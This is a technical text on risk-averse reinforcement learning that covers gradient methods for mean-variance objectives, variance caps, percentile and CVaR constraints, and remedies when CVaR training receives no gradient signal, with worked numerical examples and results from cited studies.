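When the model is unknown or too large to solve exactly, an agent can improve its policy in small steps by following the gradient of the mean-variance objective. The policy can take the reward accumulated so far as an extra input, so it needs no table of possible totals. But the agent may stop at a local optimum, and the gradient of the variance is harder to estimate than the gradient of the mean.

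### The slope of the variance

Let $z=\sum_t \nabla\log\pi_\theta(a_t|s_t)$ be the summed gradient for one episode. The likelihood-ratio formula works for any score of a finished episode, so $\nabla\mathbb{E}[G]=\mathbb{E}[Gz]$ and $\nabla\mathbb{E}[G^2]=\mathbb{E}[G^2z]$. Differentiating $\mathbb{E}[G^2]-\mathbb{E}[G]^2$ then gives

$$\nabla\mathrm{Var}(G)=\mathbb{E}[G^2z]-2\,\mathbb{E}[G]\,\mathbb{E}[Gz].$$

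The last term is a product of two expectations, which causes the double-sampling problem. If an agent estimates both expectations from the same episodes, the errors in the two estimates are correlated and the product is biased.

Suppose the operator in the two-day workshop runs the machine fast on the first day with probability $\theta$. The return is 6 after a slow start, and 8 or 4 after a fast one. The variance is $4\theta$, so its true slope in $\theta$ is 4. An agent that uses one episode to estimate both the mean return and its gradient computes $G^2z-2G\cdot Gz=-G^2z$, which averages −4, so it would learn to increase the variance while trying to reduce it. With $n$ episodes in the batch, the estimate averages $4-8/n$, which is 0 for two episodes, 3.2 for ten and 3.84 for fifty.

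The direct remedy is to estimate $\mathbb{E}[G]$ from one set of episodes and $\mathbb{E}[Gz]$ from another, as Luo and colleagues do by splitting each batch in two. An agent that can run several complete episodes doesn't need a simulator that can draw two next states from the same state, though Luo and colleagues note that some researchers consider double sampling impossible without one. The agent can also avoid splitting the batch by multiplying each episode's $z$ by the average squared distance between its return and the returns of the *other* episodes. The average of these products is an unbiased estimate of the slope.

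Noise is a separate problem. A baseline reduces it, as it does for the mean, and the slope becomes

$$\nabla\mathrm{Var}(G)=\mathbb{E}\big[(G-\mu)^2z\big],\qquad \mu=\mathbb{E}[G].$$

In the workshop with $\theta=\tfrac12$ and a known mean of 6, single-episode estimates have a standard deviation of 68 using $(G^2-2\mu G)z$ and 4 using $(G-\mu)^2z$. The first estimator therefore needs 289 times as many episodes for the same accuracy.

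### Estimating the mean on a faster timescale

An agent that learns from one episode at a time can take $\mathbb{E}[G]$ from earlier episodes. Tamar, Di Castro and Mannor (2012), in *Policy Gradients with Variance Related Risk Criteria*, keep running estimates $m$ of the mean and $v$ of the variance, and penalise the policy only when $v$ exceeds a cap $c$. After each episode, the agent makes three updates:

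$$\begin{aligned} m &\leftarrow m+a\,(G-m),\\ v &\leftarrow v+a\,(G^2-m^2-v),\\ \theta &\leftarrow \theta+b\,\big[G-2\lambda\max(0,v-c)\,(G^2-2mG)\big]\,z. \end{aligned}$$

(The update printed in the paper omits the last $G$, which its own gradient formula requires.)

The policy's step size $b$ must shrink faster than $a$, so that $b/a$ tends to zero. The policy then changes slowly enough for $m$ and $v$ to keep up with it, and $m$ stays close to $\mathbb{E}[G]$. Tamar and colleagues prove that the policy converges to a local optimum of the penalised objective.

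With a finite $\lambda$, the policy's variance may slightly exceed the cap. In the coupon example, the safe bet has variance 19, the risky bet has variance 743 and the cap is 400. With $\lambda=0.0001$ the agent settles on a mixture whose variance is about 30 above the cap, and with $\lambda=0.001$ the excess is about 3. The designer can start with a small $\lambda$ and increase it in stages, resuming training from the last policy each time.

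Tamar and colleagues tested the method on a simulated investor who could hold cash at a fixed interest rate or lock money into an asset with a higher rate and some risk of default. The policy trained only for the mean took more risk and earned more than the policy with a variance cap of 20. A third policy, which maximised the Sharpe ratio, almost never bought the risky asset. This is probably because they defined the ratio as the mean divided by the standard deviation, and cash earned a positive return, so the ratio could become very large as the risk approached zero. Measuring the mean relative to the return on cash, as is usual in finance, removes this incentive.

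### Enforcing a cap with a Lagrange multiplier

The agent can also learn the penalty. The Lagrangian method combines the mean and the cap in one function,

$$L(\theta,\lambda)=\mathbb{E}[G]-\lambda\,\big(\mathrm{Var}(G)-c\big),$$

which the policy tries to maximise and the multiplier $\lambda\ge0$ to minimise. Prashanth and Fu present it as a template for any risk constraint. For rewards and a variance cap, the updates are

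$$\begin{aligned} \theta &\leftarrow \theta+b\,\big[\widehat{\nabla}\,\mathbb{E}[G]-\lambda\,\widehat{\nabla}\,\mathrm{Var}(G)\big],\\ \lambda &\leftarrow \lambda+d\,\big(\widehat{\mathrm{Var}}(G)-c\big), \end{aligned}$$

where hats mark estimates and the algorithm keeps both $\theta$ and $\lambda$ within fixed bounds. The multiplier works like a price on variance, rising while the policy is over the cap and falling while it is under.

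The multiplier has to change more slowly than the policy. Otherwise it overshoots, because it is updated using the variance of a policy that has not yet adjusted to the multiplier's last change. The theory requires the step-size ratio $d/b$ to tend to zero, which imitates training the policy in an inner loop with the multiplier fixed and adjusting the multiplier in an outer loop. The ratio can shrink slowly. With $b=n^{-0.8}$ and $d=n^{-1}$ at update $n$, it falls to one tenth only after 100,000 updates, so starting with a much smaller $d$ is more practical.

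These updates would lead to a global solution if $L$ were concave in the policy parameters, but it generally isn't, and finding the global optimum is NP-hard. Prashanth and Fu therefore guarantee only a local saddle point, where no small change to the policy improves $L$ at the current $\lambda$ and the updates leave $\lambda$ unchanged.

The earlier two-step problem shows how a local optimum can trap an agent even with a fixed penalty. A coin toss pays 0 or 1, and the agent then takes or refuses another 1. With a penalty of 4, suppose the agent always takes the 1 after a 0 and refuses it with probability $q$ after a 1. Its score is $0.5-q/2+q^2$. Gradient ascent leads to $q=0$ and a score of 0.5 if $q$ starts below one quarter, but to the best plan, $q=1$, with a score of 1 if it starts above one quarter. Training from several starting policies helps, but it doesn't give the guarantee that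 global search provides for known models.

A local saddle point may not exist. In the coupon example, the best policy under a cap of 400 takes the risky bet 52% of the time. At $\lambda\approx0.0059$ the score has zero slope at this mixture, but nearby mixtures score higher, so noise pushes the agent away from it. The agent then moves to the risky bet and exceeds the cap, and the multiplier rises. Once $\lambda$ passes about 0.0061, the agent switches to the safe bet, and the multiplier falls until the agent switches back to the risky bet at about 0.0058. Slowing the multiplier makes this cycle longer but does not end it.

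Penalizing the squared gap between the variance and the cap does end it. Subtracting $k(\mathrm{Var}(G)-c)^2$ from $L$, with $k$ as small as 0.000001, makes the 52% mixture a maximum in this example. The designer could instead save both policies and choose between them at random at the start of each episode.

### Adding a critic

The updates described so far use complete returns, which are noisy in long episodes. In 2013, Prashanth and Ghavamzadeh introduced actor-critic methods for problems with a cap on variance. The critic learns fastest, the policy more slowly, and the multiplier slowest.

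In a discounted problem, the critic needs the expected return $V(s)$ and the expected squared return $M(s)$. The slope of $V$ at the starting state has the usual form, but the slope of $M$ is

$$\nabla M(s_0)=\sum_{t\ge0}\gamma^{2t}\,\mathbb{E}\big[W(s_t,a_t)\,\nabla\log\pi_\theta(a_t|s_t)+2\gamma\,r(s_t,a_t)\,\nabla V(s_{t+1})\big],$$

where $W(s,a)$ is the expected squared return after taking action $a$ in state $s$. Prashanth and Ghavamzadeh point out two difficulties. The formula weights later states by powers of $\gamma^2$, while the slope of the mean uses powers of $\gamma$. At $\gamma=0.9$, a state ten steps ahead has a weight of 0.12 in one formula and 0.35 in the other, so the same sample of states does not suit both. The last term also requires the slope of $V$ at every state the agent might visit, instead of only at the start.

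They avoid both difficulties by running the current policy alongside a randomly perturbed copy and comparing the critic's estimates for the two (SPSA). They prove convergence to a local saddle point, with assumptions that include a critic linear in fixed features. (In the algorithm that Prashanth and Fu later printed for this case, the multiplier line subtracts twice the mean where it should subtract the mean squared.)

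In their traffic-light simulation, the variance-constrained controllers had a higher average cost than the risk-neutral ones, but their costs varied less. Panda and colleagues report that later researchers proved that a related method converges with very large neural networks and derived finite-sample bounds for a version that uses SPSA. They also warn that errors in a variance critic can make the policy oscillate or become too cautious. A designer can avoid that risk by using complete returns if episodes are short enough to run in batches.

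### The dual form

Tengyang Xie and colleagues removed the product of expectations in 2018 by using Fenchel duality, which here amounts to the identity

$$\mathbb{E}[G]^2=\max_y\big(2y\,\mathbb{E}[G]-y^2\big).$$

Substituting it into the mean-variance objective gives the same search over a pseudo mean $y$ as in the exact methods, with each episode scored as $G-\lambda(G-y)^2$. For a fixed $y$, the agent can compute this score from one finished episode and use it to form an unbiased estimate of the gradient. Block coordinate ascent alternates between improving the policy with $y$ fixed and moving $y$ towards the policy's mean return.

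A policy-gradient step thus replaces dynamic programming. The resulting update is close to the two-timescale method, with $y$ in place of the running mean $m$, and it can get stuck at the same local optima.

### Switching to per-step variance

Penalising the variance of single-step rewards makes training much easier. In a discounted problem, let $R$ be the reward at a randomly chosen step, where step $t$ (counting from 0) has probability $(1-\gamma)\gamma^t$. In 2020, Lorenzo Bisi and colleagues proposed maximising $\mathbb{E}[R]-\lambda\mathrm{Var}(R)$. This is an ordinary reinforcement learning problem with the reward $r-\lambda(r-\mathbb{E}[R])^2$, except that $\mathbb{E}[R]$ changes with the policy. They handled this with a trust-region method, which limits how far each update moves the policy.

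In 2021, Shangtong Zhang and colleagues applied the same duality to this objective. Their method fixes $y$ at the current average reward, trains on the reward

$$\hat r=r-\lambda r^2+2\lambda ry,$$

and then updates $y$. While $y$ is fixed, the designer can use any standard algorithm, including Q-learning and actor-critic methods.

The same idea guarantees steady progress for a process that never ends. As in the exact methods, when $y$ is fixed, a policy's score under the modified reward is never higher than its true score. If $y$ is the current policy's mean, any policy that beats the current one under the modified reward therefore also beats it on the real objective. Hu and Xia (2025), in *Policy Optimization and Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning for Mean-variance Team Stochastic Games*, extend such methods to several agents with a shared objective. The agents update one at a time, because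 simultaneous updates would change the problem each of them faces. Hu and Xia prove that the basic algorithm converges to a point of zero slope, and they give a modified version that reaches a strict local optimum and a trust-region version for unknown models.

The justification for using per-step variance as a substitute is the bound

$$\mathrm{Var}(G)\le\frac{\mathrm{Var}(R)}{(1-\gamma)^2},$$

which Luo and colleagues attribute to Bisi's group. At $\gamma=0.99$ the factor is 10,000, so a small per-step variance can still allow a large variance of the return.

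The two variances can also rank policies in opposite order. Suppose an undiscounted task lasts ten steps. One policy alternates between rewards of 0 and 2, so its total is always 10. Another policy earns the same reward at every step of an episode, either 0.5 or 1.5 depending on a coin toss at the start.

| Policy | Mean return | Variance of the return | Per-step variance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alternating 0 and 2 | 10 | 0 | 1 |
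| Steady 0.5 or steady 1.5 | 10 | 25 | 0.25 |

An agent that penalises per-step variance chooses the steady policy, although its total may be 5 or 15.

Luo and colleagues add that the modified reward can discourage progress early in training. Suppose the agent receives a reward of −1 for each ordinary step and 10 for reaching the goal, and $\lambda=0.1$. Before the agent has found the goal, $y$ is about −1. The modified reward is then −0.9 for an ordinary step but 10 − 10 − 2 = −2 for reaching the goal, even though the goal involves no risk. A designer can avoid this by training for the mean first and adding the penalty once the agent reaches the goal reliably.

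### Multiplying every reward by 10

The effect of a variance penalty depends on the units of reward, as the choice between the two coupon bets showed. Multiplying every reward by 10 multiplies the mean by 10 and the variance by 100, which has the same effect as making $\lambda$ ten times larger. A penalty on the Gini deviation avoids this problem because the Gini deviation is also multiplied by 10, like the mean.

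| Objective | Safe bet | Risky bet | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean − 0.001 × variance | 18.98 | 22.56 | risky |
| The same, rewards × 10 | 188.1 | 158.7 | safe |
| Mean − 0.2 × Gini deviation | 18.81 | 20.55 | risky |
| The same, rewards × 10 | 188.1 | 205.5 | risky |

To keep the original objective after such a change, the designer must divide $\lambda$ by 10 or multiply a variance cap by 100. In the Lagrangian method, the multiplier's step size must fall by a factor of 1,000, because the gap to the cap becomes 100 times larger while the right $\lambda$ becomes 10 times smaller. Software that automatically rescales rewards during training causes the same problem less obviously, since the effective penalty changes whenever the scale does.

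### Nine measures of spread compared

Luo and colleagues compared nine measures of spread in 2025, subtracting a multiple $\lambda$ of each from the mean return. They used four simulated tasks in which the risky behaviour is easy to see:

- **Maze:** each step costs 1, and the shortest route crosses a cell with a random reward that also averages −1. A longer route avoids it. The noise came in four forms, including one with rare outliers.
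- **LunarLander:** a spacecraft has to land safely, and landing on the right half of the ground adds noise with a standard deviation of 100.
- **InvertedPendulum:** a cart balances a pole for up to 300 steps at 1 point per step, with noise of standard deviation 10 on every step spent to the right of a line.
- **HalfCheetah:** a two-legged robot runs for 500 steps, with noise of standard deviation 50 in one region.

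The first three tasks used REINFORCE with a baseline and batches of 30 or 50 episodes. HalfCheetah used PPO, a policy-gradient method that limits the size of each policy change, with batches of 12 episodes. Results were averages over ten training seeds.

| Measure | Definition | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Variance | Average squared distance from the mean | Often learned neither a cautious policy nor a good risk-neutral one |
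| Semi-variance | The same, counting only returns below the mean | As for variance |
| Standard deviation | Square root of the variance | Good when the noise was close to normal, unreliable otherwise |
| Semi-standard deviation | Square root of the semi-variance | Good except on HalfCheetah |
| Mean deviation | Average distance from the mean | Good except on HalfCheetah |
| Mean-median deviation | Average distance from the median | No clear caution on LunarLander or InvertedPendulum |
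| Inter-quantile range | 90th percentile minus 10th | Often cautious, but very sensitive to $\lambda$ |
| Gini deviation | Half the average gap between two returns | Consistent on all tasks |
| CVaR deviation | Mean minus the 20% CVaR | Consistent on all tasks, and slightly faster in the maze |

On LunarLander, agents trained with CVaR deviation, Gini deviation, mean deviation or semi-standard deviation landed on the quiet side more than 80% of the time, compared with less than 60% for those trained with standard deviation or mean-median deviation. On HalfCheetah, agents trained with any measure except variance or semi-variance spent less time in the noisy region and earned higher returns than agents trained with ordinary PPO.

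Luo and colleagues attribute the failure of variance to the squared return in its gradient. The gradient of the Gini deviation multiplies an episode's $z$ by the average distance of its return from the other returns, apart from a constant, while the gradient of variance multiplies it by the average *squared* distance. An episode whose return is 100 away from the rest therefore counts ten times as much as one 10 away under the Gini deviation, but a hundred times as much under variance. CVaR deviation also weights episodes in proportion to distance, measured from the 20th percentile. In the maze, the variance gradient was much noisier than the others, and variance failed even with a learning rate ten times smaller than the one used for most measures.

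The choice of penalty weights $\lambda$ probably contributed as well. Within each task, all nine measures used the same range of $\lambda$, although variance has different units from most of the others. On InvertedPendulum, an agent that stays in the noisy region for 300 steps has a return variance of about 30,000. Even the smallest $\lambda$ tested, 0.2, gives a penalty of about 6,000, while the maximum return is 300.

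Such a penalty can also stop an agent from learning the task at all. In the maze, an agent that never finds the goal always returns −100. If it learns to reach the goal in half of its episodes, with a return of −20 in those episodes, its mean rises to −60, but its variance rises from 0 to 1,600. With the smallest maze penalty, 0.1, its score drops from −100 to −220, so failing every time scores higher. With a Gini penalty of 1, the half-trained agent scores −80, which is better than −100. The comparison is good evidence that the Gini and CVaR deviations are easier to use, but it does not show that variance would fail with a penalty suited to its units.

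### Failures and remedies

| Failure | Symptom | Remedy |
|---|---|---|
| Collapse to inactivity | Almost no variance, and a mean no better than doing nothing | Train for the mean first, then raise the penalty slowly; replace a Sharpe ratio with a cap on the variance |
| Discarded reward after good luck | The agent refuses free reward only when its earlier rewards were high | Use an objective that cannot fall when every outcome stays the same or improves |
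| Penalised upside | The best returns disappear while the worst stay the same | Penalise the CVaR deviation instead of the variance |
| Oscillating multiplier | $\lambda$ and the variance keep rising and falling in turn | Slow the multiplier and average the variance over more episodes; if the cycle continues, penalise the squared gap to the cap |

To test whether a trained agent discards reward because of its objective, the designer can put it in a state where extra reward is available and change only the record of what it has earned so far. If the agent takes the extra reward when the record is low and refuses it when the record is high, the objective is the cause. Hiding past rewards from the policy prevents this, but it also stops the agent from responding sensibly to earlier losses.

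Changing the measure of spread solves the problem only if the penalty is small enough. The penalty can be at most 1 for the Gini, semi-standard and CVaR deviations, and at most one half for the mean deviation. No positive penalty is small enough for the variance or the standard deviation. For example, a free 10% chance of winning 10 has a mean of 1 and a Gini deviation of 0.9. With a Gini penalty of 1.3, it scores 1 − 1.3 × 0.9 = −0.17, so the agent refuses it.

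Luo and colleagues chose Gini penalties of 1.3 or 1.4 for three of the four kinds of maze noise. Of their four most reliable measures, only the CVaR deviation had penalties within its limit in every maze, at 0.6 and 0.7. At 0.6, the objective equals 40% of the mean plus 60% of the average over the worst fifth of episodes, so an agent cannot raise its score by throwing reward away.

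## Training a policy under percentile and tail constraints

A penalty on spread limits bad outcomes only indirectly. A designer who knows which outcomes are unacceptable can instead cap the probability of missing a target, or require the average return of the worst episodes to stay above a minimum. The Lagrangian method from the previous section handles both constraints, but the gradients are harder to estimate because most of the information about them comes from rare episodes.

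### Why a percentile is hard to improve

In the two-day workshop, let $\theta$ again be the probability of a fast start. A fast start returns 8 or 4 with equal probability, and the alternative returns a certain 6. The 10th percentile of the return is 6 when $\theta$ is at most 0.2 and 4 when $\theta$ is higher. Its slope with respect to $\theta$ is zero everywhere except at the jump, so an agent that uses gradient ascent on the percentile never changes $\theta$.

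If returns vary continuously, the percentile $\nu$ does have a useful slope:

$$\nabla \nu = -\frac{\nabla \Pr(G \le g)\big|_{g=\nu}}{f(\nu)},$$

where $f(\nu)$ is the density of returns at the percentile. When a policy change makes low returns more likely, the percentile has to fall until a fraction $\alpha$ lies below it again, and it falls further where returns are sparse. The agent would have to estimate this density from the few returns near $\nu$ and then divide by it, which magnifies the error.

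Fixing the target removes the density. In the workshop, the probability of missing a target of 6 is $\theta/2$, with a slope of one half at every $\theta$. This probability is the mean of a score that is 1 for a miss and 0 otherwise, so the likelihood-ratio formula applies. With $z$ again standing for an episode's summed gradient of log-probabilities,

$$\nabla \Pr(G < b) = \mathbb{E}\big[\mathbf{1}\{G<b\}\, z\big].$$

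Chow and colleagues use this to maximise the mean while keeping the probability of a miss at or below $\alpha$. After a batch of $N$ episodes, the agent makes two updates:

$$\begin{aligned}\theta &\leftarrow \theta + \frac{\eta_\theta}{N}\sum_i \big(G_i - \lambda\,\mathbf{1}\{G_i<b\}\big)\, z_i,\\ \lambda &\leftarrow \lambda + \eta_\lambda\Big(\frac1N\sum_i \mathbf{1}\{G_i<b\} - \alpha\Big).\end{aligned}$$

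The multiplier $\lambda$ is the penalty for each miss. As with a variance cap, it rises while the policy violates the constraint, and it must change more slowly than the policy.

### The slope of the tail average

CVaR has a slope that does not involve the density. Write it as an integral over the worst returns:

$$\mathrm{CVaR}_\alpha(G) = \frac1\alpha\int_{-\infty}^{\nu} g\, f(g)\, dg .$$

A change in the policy alters the density below $\nu$ and also moves $\nu$ itself, so

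$$\nabla \mathrm{CVaR}_\alpha(G) = \frac1\alpha\Big[\int_{-\infty}^{\nu} g\,\nabla f(g)\,dg + \nu f(\nu)\nabla\nu\Big].$$

By the percentile formula, $f(\nu)\nabla\nu$ equals minus the integral of $\nabla f$ below $\nu$. The density at $\nu$ cancels, which leaves

$$\nabla \mathrm{CVaR}_\alpha(G) = \frac1\alpha\,\mathbb{E}\big[\mathbf{1}\{G\le\nu\}\,(G-\nu)\,z\big].$$

Tamar, Glassner and Mannor (2014) derived this formula and the training method based on it in *Optimizing the CVaR via Sampling*. They warn against applying the ordinary policy gradient to the worst episodes, which would replace $G-\nu$ with $G$. A baseline only reduces noise when the objective is the mean, but this formula requires the baseline $\nu$. Without it, adding 1,000 to every return would change the estimated slope, even though it would not change how the policies compare.

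Here is one update from 20 episodes at a risk level of 10%. An agent chooses once per episode between a shortcut and a detour, and takes the shortcut with probability $1/(1+e^{-\theta})$. At $\theta=0$ this is one half, and $z$ is ½ for a shortcut and −½ for a detour. Suppose the returns are −30, −10, 2 and seventeen values between 3 and 12, and the two worst episodes both took the shortcut. The threshold is the lowest return left after removing the worst 10%, which is 2. The estimated slope is

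$$\frac{1}{0.1\cdot 20}\Big[(-30-2)\cdot\tfrac12 + (-10-2)\cdot\tfrac12\Big] = -11 .$$

With a step size of 0.05, $\theta$ falls to −0.55 and the probability of the shortcut drops from 50% to 37%. Only two episodes contributed to the update, and doubling the seventeen best returns would not change it.

The algorithm printed in Tamar and colleagues' paper uses the second-lowest return as the threshold. The episode that returned −10 then has a weight of zero, and the estimate of −5 comes from a single episode. The two rules agree for large batches. Either way, the estimate is biased because the threshold comes from the same episodes, but Tamar and colleagues prove that the bias shrinks at least as fast as $1/\sqrt N$. Their guarantee of convergence to a local optimum assumes continuous returns and batches that keep growing, even if slowly.

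They tested the method on Tetris, with 1,000 games per update and a risk level of 5%. The resulting policy had a somewhat lower average score than one trained the ordinary way, but did better in the tail. It was less likely to build deep wells, which can score highly when filled but raise the height of the board.

### Adding a floor under the tail average

To maximise the mean while keeping CVaR at or above a floor $b$, Chow and colleagues learn the threshold as a third variable instead of sorting each batch. Their three updates, for rewards, are

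$$\begin{aligned}\nu &\leftarrow \nu + \eta_\nu\,\lambda\Big(1-\frac{1}{\alpha N}\sum_i \mathbf{1}\{G_i\le\nu\}\Big),\\ \theta &\leftarrow \theta + \frac{\eta_\theta}{N}\sum_i\Big(G_i-\frac{\lambda}{\alpha}\max(\nu-G_i,0)\Big)z_i,\\ \lambda &\leftarrow \lambda + \eta_\lambda\Big(b-\nu+\frac{1}{\alpha N}\sum_i\max(\nu-G_i,0)\Big).\end{aligned}$$

The threshold $\nu$ rises while fewer than a fraction $\alpha$ of returns lie at or below it, so it tracks that percentile. The policy maximizes its return minus a penalty proportional to its shortfall below $\nu$. The multiplier $\lambda$ rises while the estimated CVaR is below the floor. The threshold must adapt fastest and the multiplier slowest. If $\lambda$ reaches zero, the threshold stops moving, but an outdated threshold can only understate the CVaR, so any error pushes the multiplier up and makes the policy more cautious.

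Chow and colleagues prove that both constrained algorithms converge with probability 1 to a locally optimal policy. The proof assumes that episode length is bounded, that the policy varies smoothly with its parameters, and that some policy strictly satisfies the constraint. They also give actor-critic versions, whose policies track the remaining threshold. The proof for the CVaR version assumes that the critic's error vanishes and that states are sampled from a discounted distribution. An agent running its policy does not sample from that distribution, and they leave this case to future work.

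Their main test is a buyer who has 20 steps to purchase an item. The price starts at 1, and at each step it doubles with probability 0.65 and otherwise halves. Waiting costs 0.1 per step, and the discount factor is 0.95. The return is minus the total cost. One constraint requires a 5% CVaR of at least −3, and the other allows at most a 5% chance of a return of −3 or worse. They tested each policy on 10,000 episodes.

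| Training method | Mean | 5% percentile | 5% CVaR |
|---|---|---|---|
| Policy gradient, risk-neutral | −1.18 | −4.01 | −4.46 |
| Policy gradient, CVaR floor | −2.00 | −2.00 | −2.00 |
| Policy gradient, chance constraint | −1.99 | −2.00 | −2.06 |
| Actor-critic, risk-neutral | −1.11 | −3.22 | −3.33 |
| Actor-critic, CVaR floor | −1.34 | −1.29 | −2.21 |
| Actor-critic, CVaR floor, SPSA | −1.33 | −1.28 | −2.15 |
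| Actor-critic, chance constraint | −1.82 | −2.30 | −4.01 |

The chance-constrained actor-critic meets its limit, but it has a lower mean than risk-neutral training and its worst 5% of episodes average −4.01, against −3.33. The tail is worse because a chance constraint limits how often episodes miss the threshold but not by how much.

The policies with a CVaR floor are much more cautious than the floor requires. Chow and colleagues attribute this to local optima and suggest combining such a policy with the risk-neutral one until the constraint just holds. If the agent picks one of the two at random before each episode, the CVaR of the mixture is at most the weighted average of the two CVaRs and usually lower. The designer therefore has to measure the mixture's CVaR and cannot interpolate it from the other two.

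The table compares the algorithms with each other but not with the best policy. The printed rules set the purchase price to at least 5, which would make every return about −3.1 or worse. If 5 is meant to be the maximum price, buying at once returns exactly −1, which is better than every average in the table.

### When the worst episodes teach nothing

At a risk level of 5%, the CVaR gradient uses only the worst one in twenty episodes and discards the successful ones, so training needs roughly twenty times as many episodes for a batch of similar size. In the workshop at a risk level of 10%, the CVaR is $6-10\theta$ when $\theta$ is at most 0.2, and 4 for every larger $\theta$. The best policy always starts slowly and scores 6. If training begins at $\theta=\tfrac12$, however, a quarter of all episodes return 4, so the worst 10% all return 4 and the slope is exactly zero. The agent therefore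 learns nothing from the half of the episodes that start slowly and return 6.

Sampling noise can correct the update when the batch is small. Among 20 episodes, there is a 9% chance of only one or two returns of 4, in which case the threshold is 6 and the update reduces $\theta$. Among 400 episodes, the corresponding chance is less than one in a trillion. Increasing the batch size, which is the usual way to reduce gradient noise, therefore makes this problem worse.

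Greenberg, Ghavamzadeh and colleagues (2022), in *Efficient Risk-Averse Reinforcement Learning*, call the problem blindness to success. They prove that if a fraction $\beta > \alpha$ of returns are tied at the lowest value, the probability of escaping within $n$ updates is at most

$$n\,e^{-2N(\beta-\alpha)^2}.$$

With 400 episodes per update, a risk level of 5% and a quarter of the returns tied, the probability of escaping within a million updates is below one in ten million.

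The Guarded Maze shows how standard CVaR training can fail. The agent loses 1 point per step, up to 32, and gains 16 for reaching the target. The short route crosses a zone where, in 20% of episodes, a guard deducts a random number of points, averaging 32. The short route has the best mean return, but the long route has the best 5% CVaR. During training, the agent took the long route in up to half of the episodes in a batch, but none of these were among the worst 5%. In most updates, the worst episodes were all ones in which the agent wandered without meeting the guard or reaching the target. These episodes all returned −32, so the gradient vanished.

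### Four ways to recover the signal

**Soft risk and targeted sampling.** Greenberg and colleagues start at a risk level of 100%, which is ordinary training, and lower it steadily to the target over the first 80% of the updates. In the workshop at $\theta=\tfrac12$, the slope at a risk level of 50% is −2, so the agent can learn to start slowly before its risk level approaches 10%.

With this schedule alone, the agent in the maze learned the short route, because that route looks best while the risk level is high. The second part of the method therefore samples difficult conditions more often, such as a guard who is there more often and charges more. It learns which conditions produce the worst returns and corrects for the oversampling by weighting each episode. A fifth of the episodes still come from the original conditions, in case the agent's weaknesses change. If the sampler could draw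 exactly from the worst fraction $\alpha$, the variance of the gradient would fall by at least a factor of $1/\alpha$.

Only the combination of sampling and the schedule found the long route. With sampling but no schedule, the agent still failed to learn from successful episodes. In a driving task with a 1% risk level, the combined method reduced the average loss in the worst episodes by 28% compared with the baselines, while standard CVaR training did worse than risk-neutral training even when measured by CVaR. In a server allocation task, the combined method kept five servers running and added more at peak times, whereas standard CVaR training kept eight running at all times.

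The method requires control over the conditions that cause bad returns, which is usual in a simulator and rare in the real world.

**Policy mixing.** *A Simple Mixture Policy Parameterization for Improving Sample Efficiency of CVaR Optimization* (2024), by Luo, Pan and colleagues, builds the policy from a risk-neutral part and an adjustable part. The agent can learn the risk-neutral part from all its data, so it needs the scarce tail episodes only to learn where to deviate. This suits problems that call for caution in only some states, such as a long drive with one dangerous junction, but is a poor fit when the risk-averse policy must differ from the risk-neutral one from the start.

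In *Return Capping*, Mead, Costen and colleagues (2025) keep every episode but replace its return $G$ with $\min(G, C)$, where $C$ is a cap. They prove that if $C$ equals the percentile of the best CVaR policy, maximising the average capped return also maximises CVaR. This is another form of the earlier search over a threshold $\nu$, since $\nu-\max(\nu-G,0)=\min(G,\nu)$. The agent can receive the capped return step by step, through the same credits for reducing a shortfall that Muni and colleagues use, so capping works with standard algorithms such as PPO.

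In the workshop, a cap of 6 turns the returns of 4, 6 and 8 into 4, 6 and 6. The average capped return is $6-\theta$, which has a slope of −1 at every $\theta$. But the agent does not know the right cap, so it moves its cap $C$ towards the percentile of its current policy. At $\theta=\tfrac12$ that percentile is 4, every capped return is 4, and the slope is zero again. Mead and colleagues therefore set a minimum cap. The CVaR of any known policy is a valid minimum because it never exceeds the right cap, and they recommend setting the minimum slightly above the CVaR of a policy that does nothing.

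The cap can also settle at a wrong value. In an earlier example, half of all episodes return 20, and the other half offer a choice between a sure 5 and an 88% chance of 20 (otherwise 0). The gamble fails in only 6% of all episodes, so its CVaR at a risk level of 10% is (0.06·0 + 0.04·20)/0.1 = 8, while the sure option's is 5. But with a cap of 5, the sure option scores higher. The 10th percentile of that policy's returns is also 5, so the cap stays there and the agent never switches to the gamble. Keeping the cap at 8 or above would prevent this.

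In a harder version of the Guarded Maze, all six training runs with return capping found the long route. A version of PPO trained only on the worst episodes found it in two of six runs, and no run with the plain CVaR gradient reached the target. Return capping was very sensitive to the minimum cap. Agents took the short route when it was set to the theoretically correct value, but a lower value worked. Mead and colleagues suggest that a low cap makes the agent indifferent to route length at first, leaving it free to explore. In a Lunar Lander task, the do-nothing policy gave a poor minimum cap, and they had to train a risk-neutral policy first to get a better cap. Policy mixing reproduced the risk-neutral policy in that task.

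**Quantile gradients.** CVaR is the average of all the percentiles below the risk level, and percentiles, unlike CVaR, have a step-by-step equation that remains valid for choosing actions. *Boosting CVaR Policy Optimization with Quantile Gradients* (Luo and Delage, 2026) uses this to add a second source of gradient, to which every episode contributes, including those with high returns. For each episode, the agent draws a level $\beta$ between 0 and $\alpha$ and updates it as rewards arrive. A critic predicts the percentiles of the future return in each state. An action is credited $\beta$ when the reward plus a randomly chosen percentile at the next state exceeds the current percentile, and debited $1-\beta$ when it falls short.

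The extra term has the same optimum as CVaR, so its weight does not change the goal. It is an open question whether the percentile updates converge from an arbitrary start, but a designer can reduce their weight to zero during training, which restores the convergence guarantee of the ordinary CVaR gradient.

Luo and Delage compared the methods with only 20 episodes per update and ten seeds. In a maze with a 10% risk level, the plain CVaR gradient failed. Return capping earned high returns but did not always choose the safe route, while their method chose it reliably. In Lunar Lander, only their method landed on the quiet side almost every time, and policy mixing barely improved on the plain gradient. The maze experiment may understate how well return capping can perform, because it used the theoretically correct cap, which Mead and colleagues had found to work badly in mazes.

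| Remedy | What it needs | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Soft risk and targeted sampling | Control over the conditions that cause bad returns | The schedule alone can teach the risk-neutral policy |
| Policy mixing | A risk-neutral policy that is right in most states | Can fall back to that policy |
| Return capping | A suitable minimum cap | Sensitive to that minimum, and the cap can settle too low |
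| Quantile gradients | An accurate critic of the return distribution | No convergence proof for the added term |

Return capping is the simplest method to try, since it changes only the rewards. If the bad episodes come from conditions that are rare in the simulator, such as emergency braking that makes up 0.2% of a lead car's actions, targeted sampling is more useful, because capping does not make those conditions occur more often. Luo and Delage suggest combining their method with either capping or targeted sampling, but they did not test the combinations.

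### Choosing the best CVaR at every step

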